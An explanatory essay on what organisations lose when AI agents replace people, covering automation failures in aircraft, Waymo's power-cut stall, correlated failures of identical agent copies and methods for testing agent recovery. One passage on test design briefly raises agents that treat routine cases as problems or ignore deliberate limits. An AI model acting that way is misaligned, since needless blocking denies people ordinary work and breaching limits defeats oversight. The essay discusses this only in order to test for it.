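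Protective systems can fail as well. Missing warnings delayed or misled the crews' diagnosis, and false ones led them to take the wrong action. Crews could not always tell which system had control of what, because changes in the automation were hidden or poorly communicated. When crews had trouble changing the set-up, control could pass to them late and all at once, often with little time left. Bainbridge had already written in 1983 that automatic systems should fail obviously.

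Rayo and colleagues meant to study help as well as hindrance, but the findings in Woods's list are almost all about hindrance. This is at least partly because they studied incidents and accidents, which leaves out the flights on which the autopilot dealt with a gust or a faulty sensor and nobody had anything to report. Supporters of Safety-II make this complaint about studies of human error, and it applies equally to studies of machines.

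Perez Gago (2025) found a more mixed picture in her thesis, which analysed investigation reports on system failures in large aircraft from 2000 to 2024. As aircraft technology changed, pilots responded better to failures of relatively simple systems. But when systems with many functions failed, pilots still had difficulty understanding what was happening and what would happen next, particularly when the first signs were delayed or subtle.

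### Driverless cars on ordinary days

Driverless taxis offer a better comparison, because the machine has completely replaced the driver. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel through January 2025, and compared their crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road.

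Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any reported injury, a suspected serious injury or an airbag deployment. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent for Waymo's cars.

The company studied its own product, which is a reason for caution, though it took the crashes from reports that federal rules require. The study also covered too few miles to draw many conclusions about deaths. At the American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have less than one death in the study's 56.7 million miles.

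These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that removing people makes a system less safe. City streets vary constantly, with cyclists, roadworks and drivers who ignore red lights, and the cars coped without a person on board. But a crash rate measures only one kind of failure. It doesn't count a car that stops in the middle of a junction because its software can't select a manoeuvre, even if the car blocks a fire engine.

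### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark across much of the city, and some of Waymo's cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, said it was looking into the stalled cars.

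Waymo published its own account a few days later. The company had foreseen dark signals and designed its cars to treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion.

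The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. It said it would now give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

A human driver at a traffic light that has lost power may be slow or careless, but she can decide what to do without waiting for a remote centre to answer. A thousand taxis have a thousand drivers who can each do this, while a thousand driverless cars that consult a remote centre rely on however many staff the company put on that shift. The load on those staff can rise sharply and saturate the centre.

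Suppose a company has 1,000 cars. On an ordinary day, each car needs help once every ten hours, and each request takes a remote helper two minutes. That makes 100 requests an hour, or 200 minutes of work, which occupies about 3.3 helpers. The company employs ten to be safe. Then the power fails, and every car needs help six times an hour. That makes 6,000 requests an hour, or 12,000 minutes of work, which would occupy 200 helpers.

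The ten helpers can answer only 300 requests an hour. If a car drives for eight minutes between requests and stops whenever it needs an answer, the fleet settles at an average of 40 cars driving, ten getting help and 950 waiting. This leaves 96% of the cars stopped in the street, even though the company had three times the staff it needed on an ordinary day.

Hiring 190 more helpers for a rare event would be expensive. The company could instead let the cars decide more on their own, as Waymo proposed. With ten helpers, the cars would have to settle more than 95% of these questions alone, since at exactly 95% the helpers would be busy every minute and a queue would still form. But each confirmation was meant to catch a possible mistake, so the company also has to know how often the helpers' answers differed from what the car would have done.

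The crash figures and the power cut are compatible, since a system can cope well with everyday conditions and still be vulnerable to rare ones. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, point out that flexibility can also make a system less reliable, because it requires extra parts and interactions. A large reduction in injuries outweighs an occasional traffic jam, though a jam that blocks ambulances is harder to weigh.

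### Can agents serve as a reserve?

Unlike people, agents don't get tired, so the half-hour limit on watching a quiet display doesn't apply to them. They can also respond faster. Bainbridge accepted that failures which develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, need a reliable automatic response. She said that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

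A company can also start more copies of an agent within minutes if it has the computing power and the money, whereas new staff take weeks or months to train. This could help with the kind of overload the remote helpers faced. If most of the 6,000 requests were routine, 190 copies of an agent could answer them by looking at the camera pictures.

However, more copies help only if they can answer the question. A car that requests help because its software can't interpret a junction gains nothing from another copy of the same software. The copy would need something the car lacks, such as a different model, a map of the power cut or permission to make a decision that the car isn't allowed to make.

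Agents can create a reserve among people too, provided that the company keeps them. Suppose ten people can each handle six cases an hour, and 50 cases arrive. Agents take over 30 of these, which leaves 20. The company may keep all ten people or cut the team to four:

| | Ten people stay | Four people stay |
|---|---|---|
| Cases an hour they can handle | 60 | 24 |
| Cases an hour they receive | 20 | 20 |
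| Room for extra cases | 40 | 4 |
| If the agents stop working and all 50 cases return | room for 10 more | 26 cases an hour go unanswered |

The agents do the same work in both columns. In the first, the company keeps paying six salaries and uses the gain as spare capacity. In the second, it takes the gain as savings and now depends on the agents for more than half of its cases. Most companies will be tempted to choose something close to the second column, because spare capacity appears in the accounts as a cost every month but is useful only when something goes wrong.

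### Lessons and weaknesses that all copies share

When one person finds a solution, others may never hear of it, as happened after Lion Air flight 43. A company can put a lesson from one agent into the software or instructions of every copy of that agent. Waymo planned to do this for power cuts, which could apply the lessons of one evening to thousands of cars.

The copies also share their weaknesses. Suppose a company has 100 agents, and each has a 10% chance of failing when a certain unfamiliar problem appears. On average ten will fail, whether the agents are different or identical. If they are different enough to fail independently, the number will usually be close to ten. But if they are identical and face the same situation, there is a 90% chance that none fails and a 10% chance that all 100 do.

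Suppose human staff can rescue 20 agents at once. If the agents fail independently, more than 20 will fail together in fewer than one in 1,000 such problems. Identical agents would exceed that limit in one problem in ten, leaving the staff with 100 failures. A company that looked only at the average number of failures would see no difference between the two fleets.

Checking has the same weakness. If two independent agents each miss a mistake 10% of the time, both miss it 1% of the time. If the second agent is a copy of the first and sees the same information, the rate may stay near 10%, even though the company pays for two agents and believes the second adds protection. Rayo and colleagues found a similar problem in aircraft, where hidden connections between automated systems could make supposedly separate backups fail together.

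A hundred people differ in experience and habits far more than a hundred copies of a language model do. The copies can still give different answers to the same question, and they usually work with different information. People aren't fully independent of each other, since they attend the same training and read the same manuals, and whole professions have shared mistaken beliefs. A company could use models from several developers, but these may have learned from much the same text and may run in the same data centres.

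The data centres matter because agents also depend on shared services. Woods cites the failure of one part of Amazon's cloud computing systems on 20 October 2025, which took down many seemingly unrelated services. He counts three more large outages at Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare within about a month. An agent meant to restore a company's website cannot do so if it runs on the cloud service that failed.

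### Companies that hired people again

Some companies discovered what they had lost only after replacing people. In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service workers. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

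Klarna kept using the assistant, though, and later that year said it was doing the work of more than 800 people. The company seems to have concluded that it needed some human staff for the cases the assistant handled badly, but could leave most of the work to the assistant.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision more fully. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a new voice system had reduced calls. The staff union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. If the union was right, the bank had been about to cut spare capacity it was already using, and had judged how many staff it needed from a fall in calls that did not last.

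Other companies report that they manage with fewer people. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had allowed it to reduce its customer support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. Salesforce sells such agents to other companies, so it has a reason to describe the change favourably. The reduction in staff is also little evidence of what happens to customers whose problems are new to the agents.

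## How can one test whether agents supply the missing capacity?

Before an organisation replaces people with agents, it has to find out which problems those people catch. It can then test the agents on similar problems and on new ones. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) concluded that methods for evaluating resilient teams of people and AI still needed development and validation. The methods have since improved, but each covers only part of what people do.

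### Counting recoveries before people leave

NASA's interviews with pilots produced good examples of recoveries but no rates. To estimate a rate, observers have to follow a random sample of cases and note each time somebody stops a problem before it does harm.

A hypothetical insurance office handles 10,000 claims a month. Observers follow 500 randomly chosen claims and afterwards ask the clerks to explain anything the observers did not understand. In ten of the claims, a clerk prevented a mistake but left no record of it. For instance, one clerk noticed that a repair estimate was for a different house and phoned the builder.

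Ten recoveries in 500 claims is a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.6%, so the office probably depends on between 100 and 360 unrecorded recoveries a month. If the observers followed 2,000 claims and found 40 recoveries, the range would narrow to about 140 to 270.

Observers also miss some recoveries, and two people who watch the same claims independently can estimate how many. Suppose one records eight recoveries and the other six, with four on both lists, so that together they have found ten. The second observer noticed half of the first one's eight, which suggests that her six are about half of all the recoveries and that the total is about 12. The true number may be higher, because both observers will tend to miss errors that a clerk corrects silently.

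Someone then has to judge what would have happened if the clerk had done nothing. If two reviewers judge each case separately, the office can at least measure how often they disagree. The reviewers should also note which recoveries only corrected the clerk's own mistake, since an agent might not have made it. They should also count the clerks' mistakes that nobody caught.

Sampling works badly for rare events. If the office needs a particular recovery twice a month, or once in 5,000 claims, a sample of 500 claims has only about a 10% chance of including one. Interviews are more useful because clerks remember their strangest cases for years, though their memories won't reliably show how often such cases occur.

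The office can next run the agent on the same 500 claims without letting it act, and check whether it would have caught the ten problems. The agent may miss some because the clerk learned the decisive fact on the phone. If so, the office must either let the agent make calls or keep somebody who does.

### Surprises that the developers have not seen

Past recoveries show only whether an agent can handle problems people have already faced. To test it on new ones, an outside team has to prepare surprises and keep them secret from the developers. Existing fault-injection tests don't meet this requirement because their faults are published.

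The team should write down which outcomes are acceptable before the test begins, then check whether the agent caused side effects as well as whether it finished the task. Some obstacles should be deliberate limits that the agent ought to respect, and some cases should contain no surprises, to detect an agent that treats routine situations as problems. Experienced staff should face the same cases with the same information, because an agent's failure rate is hard to interpret without theirs for comparison.

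An agent that gets through 300 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. For *n* trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

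The bound applies only to the kinds of surprise the testers sampled, and it assumes the trials are independent. If the 300 trials were 30 variations on each of ten surprises, an agent that could handle one variation would probably handle the other 29. The test would then be closer to ten independent trials than 300, and ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

By the same arithmetic, an agent in the insurance office that catches all ten problems in the replayed claims might still miss as many as 26% of such problems in the long run.

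To show that an agent fails in fewer than one in 10,000 surprises, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. It is hard to see how anyone could invent that many distinct surprises.

### Testing people and machines together

Many organisations will keep some people working beside the machine, and separate tests of each can't predict how they will do together. Woods and his colleagues Dane Morey and Mike Rayo developed joint activity testing at Ohio State University to measure how people and a machine perform together as problems get harder. The tests include cases in which the machine does well, moderately and badly.

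Morey, Rayo and Woods describe their largest experiment in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary for the website AI Frontiers. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated how concerned they were about each one. They worked under four conditions:

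- no help from AI
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- the patient's data with AI annotations that marked the relevant parts
- both the prediction and the annotations

Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for the others. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

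These percentages are relative to the difference between participants' average ratings of the two groups of patients without AI. If they had rated emergencies at 7 out of 10 and other patients at 4, a drop of 100% would bring an emergency down to 4, the same as other patients.

The algorithm did badly on some cases that participants found easy on their own, and they didn't reliably recognise when its predictions were wrong. The annotations hardly helped, even when the data they marked did not support the prediction. Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

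An average would hide the cases in which predictions made performance worse. If predictions improved nurses' performance by 60% in 95 of 100 cases and worsened it by 110% in the other five, the average would still be a 51.5% improvement. A hospital that saw only the average would not know that nurses were misjudging patients they could have judged correctly without the predictions.

The experiment is good evidence that a person beside an AI system is not automatically a safeguard. It is weaker evidence about recovery, because most participants were undergraduates, and they worked through finished cases in which they could not visit the patient, ask a colleague or look again an hour later. Nurses on a ward catch many problems in these ways. The experiment also did not test how well people and machines coordinate when an event disrupts work in progress, or whether they can resume it afterwards,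 which Woods describes as a broader aim for joint activity testing.

Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a promotional description for possible users, also claims that testers can extrapolate from JAT results to rare situations outside the test. This may work when the new situation differs only in degree, such as when a nurse has twelve patients instead of eight. But a trend across increasingly difficult cases gives no reason to expect a particular result when the problem is of a different kind.

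### When good advice turns bad

Each case in the nurse experiment was separate, but a person who works with an agent for months may come to trust it and then have to notice that it has got worse. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five earlier experiments with 1,074 participants to measure how well people cope with bad advice. In one of those experiments, the advice got worse partway through.

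In that experiment, people chose chess moves, saw an AI suggestion and then made a final choice. For one group, the accuracy of the suggestions fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth position. The share of good final moves was 69.6% in the ten positions before the change, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. The players' first choices, made before they saw the advice, did not get noticeably worse. In the first five positions after the change, they did about as well as if they had accepted every suggestion.

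The players had begun to adapt by the end, but of the 48 whose results Liu could analyse individually, only about four got back to 90% of their earlier score. This figure overstates their failure to adapt, because the earlier score included the benefit of good advice. A player who realised at once that the advice was bad and ignored it would drop to her unaided level, and Liu's measure would count this as a loss unless she played as well alone as with help. A fairer test would also compare each player's score with her unaided score.

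In an experiment where people judged art, those who did better when the AI's advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right, so ignoring the AI altogether is not a solution. Liu therefore recommends that testers report how people perform with both right and wrong advice, along with the baseline, the exact change in the AI's quality and how long they observed people afterwards.

Training may not help as much as it seems to. In another of the experiments, a tutorial made people better at estimating their own performance, but they did no better when the AI was wrong. A company that checked only whether its staff's self-estimates had improved would have considered the tutorial a success.

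### Hollnagel's questionnaire

Hollnagel's Resilience Analysis Grid is a questionnaire on how well an organisation can respond, monitor, anticipate and learn. *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (Hollnagel, 2010) suggests first rating each of these four abilities on a six-step scale from "excellent" to "missing". More detailed questions follow, such as how quickly the organisation can respond, how long it can keep this up, and how it knows that its warning signs are valid. Each organisation adapts the questions to its own work, and people should rate how it normally works rather than its latest accidents.

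One objection to the Grid is that it records opinion. A team that has never faced a serious surprise may sincerely rate its readiness as excellent. *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare* (Safi, Thude and colleagues, 2022) found twelve studies that had used the Grid, mostly through interviews and staff surveys. All twelve reported that it helped in understanding everyday work, but only one had repeated the assessment, and it was unclear whether anyone's suggestions had improved care.

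The answers also depend on who gives them. *The resilient potential behaviours in an Internal Medicine Department* reports that questions about anticipation made little sense to frontline staff, because managers did that work. Organisations also can't easily compare their scores. *Resilience Analysis Grid–Rasch Rating Scale Model for Measuring Organizational Resilience Potential* (2025) proposes a statistical method for putting them on a common scale, but tests it only on artificial data.

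The arithmetic can also mislead. *Measurement of resilience potential*, which presents a version for emergency departments, turns ratings into scores by measuring areas on a chart, and acknowledges that the order of the axes affects the result. Suppose the four abilities are on four axes at right angles, with ratings of 4, 4, 1 and 1. The same ratings produce a shape with an area of 12.5 if the two high ones are next to each other, and 8 if they are opposite each other.

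The Grid can still help an organisation that introduces agents. If the same staff answer its questions before and after, and their ratings for monitoring fall, managers should ask what people no longer see. But the ratings can't establish that an agent is ready for a surprise. The manager who bought the agent has a reason to rate it highly, and the agent's description of its own abilities would be no better evidence. The questions are probably most useful as a checklist for observers.

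### Measuring recovery in household robots

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures what an agent does instead of relying on opinion. Embodied agents are AI systems that act through a body, in this case simulated robots that fetch and move household objects. The researchers ran ten systems on 400 tasks and introduced disturbances by changing the surroundings, the objects or the wording of the instructions.

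They based their measures on Woods's concepts. *Recovery cost* covers the time from when a robot's work departs from its normal course until it is acceptable again. For each step, they multiply the time it took, relative to normal, by a score for the extra planning, movement and risk. They add up the results and divide by the work that remained when the trouble started. If ten units of work remained and recovery took five steps of normal length, each with a score of 4, the recovery cost would be (5 × 4)/10 = 2.

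*Stability* measures how much a robot's behaviour fluctuates after small changes in its task or surroundings. *Stress capacity*, the third measure, is the greatest disturbance, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which performance stays acceptable.

| System | Tasks completed successfully | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Stress capacity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.66 |
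| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.85 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.50 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.21 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.72 |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeed about equally often, but Reflexion needs nearly five times as much effort to recover. A success rate alone would not show this, and the difference matters if each extra attempt takes time or might break something.

None of these measures is enough to judge a system on its own. ReAct has the lowest recovery cost of all ten systems but also one of the lowest success rates. CycleVLA fails almost four tasks in five, yet its stress capacity is more than three times AgentEvolver's. The researchers' definition of "acceptable" may partly explain this. They compare progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and safety with minimum standards and average the worst few results. A robot whose two worst results were 80% of the safety standard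 and 130% of another standard would pass, because the two average 105%.

Recovery cost mostly captures a return to an earlier standard rather than adaptation, since the researchers define the normal course by undisturbed runs. The pilots of Qantas flight 32 never got back to a normal flight, but they worked out a different way to fly a damaged aircraft. A measure of this kind might well have recorded a very high recovery cost or no recovery at all.

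Stress capacity is closer to Woods's graceful extensibility, but it measures when performance becomes unacceptable, while Woods is mainly interested in what a system can still do beyond that point. The researchers also chose the disturbances in advance. They left out sustained adaptability, Woods's term for the ability to keep adapting over long periods, because it is harder to observe during a task. They could measure it by exposing the same system to unfamiliar disturbances over months and checking whether it handles the later ones better.

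### Removing people, keeping a reserve or keeping them in the work

The insurance office can now compare the harm the agent would prevent with the harm it would let through. Suppose the clerks make 60 harmful mistakes a month that nobody catches, and the agent would make 20. Replacing the clerks would prevent 40 mistakes a month, but would add one for each problem that the clerks would have caught and the agent misses. If the clerks catch 360 problems a month and every mistake does equal harm, replacing them reduces harm only if the agent misses fewer than 40 of those problems, or about 11%.

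Catching all ten problems in the replayed claims isn't enough to justify replacement, because the agent might still miss as many as 26% of problems, or more than 90 a month. By the 3/*n* rule, it would have to catch about 27 in a row to lower that upper bound to 11%. If 2% of claims have problems, the observers would need to follow about 1,350 claims to find 27.

The office could reasonably remove the clerks if the agent passed this test, did at least as well as they did on surprises kept secret beforehand, and made only mistakes that the office could find and reverse, such as overpaying a claim. Test results alone can't justify removing people from work where a failure could kill a planeload of people, because that failure can't be reversed and no feasible number of trials would show that such failures are rare enough.

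Keeping people in reserve makes sense if the agent handles ordinary cases well and recognises most of those it can't handle. If the agent hands over 70% of the cases it can't handle, and the people on call resolve 80% of those in time, they resolve only 56% of all the cases the agent can't handle. The office can use unannounced drills to measure how often the people on call resolve cases in time. It should repeat the drills after three, six and twelve months, since people who no longer do the work may get slower.

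If the agent often fails without detecting it, a reserve is of little use because nobody will call on it. People then need to stay involved in the work, as long as they still catch the agent's mistakes when they can see its answer. If they do worse with a misleading answer than with none, as the nurses did, the office has to change how they use the agent. It could have clerks reach their own decision first, or show them the agent's answer only on request. Liu cites a 2025 study by Nair and colleagues in which misleading advice swayed people less when they had asked for it.

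Before laying anyone off, the office could also assign claims at random to clerks or agents for several months and have auditors check the work without knowing who handled each claim. If the agents did worse, the office could still give the claims back to the clerks.
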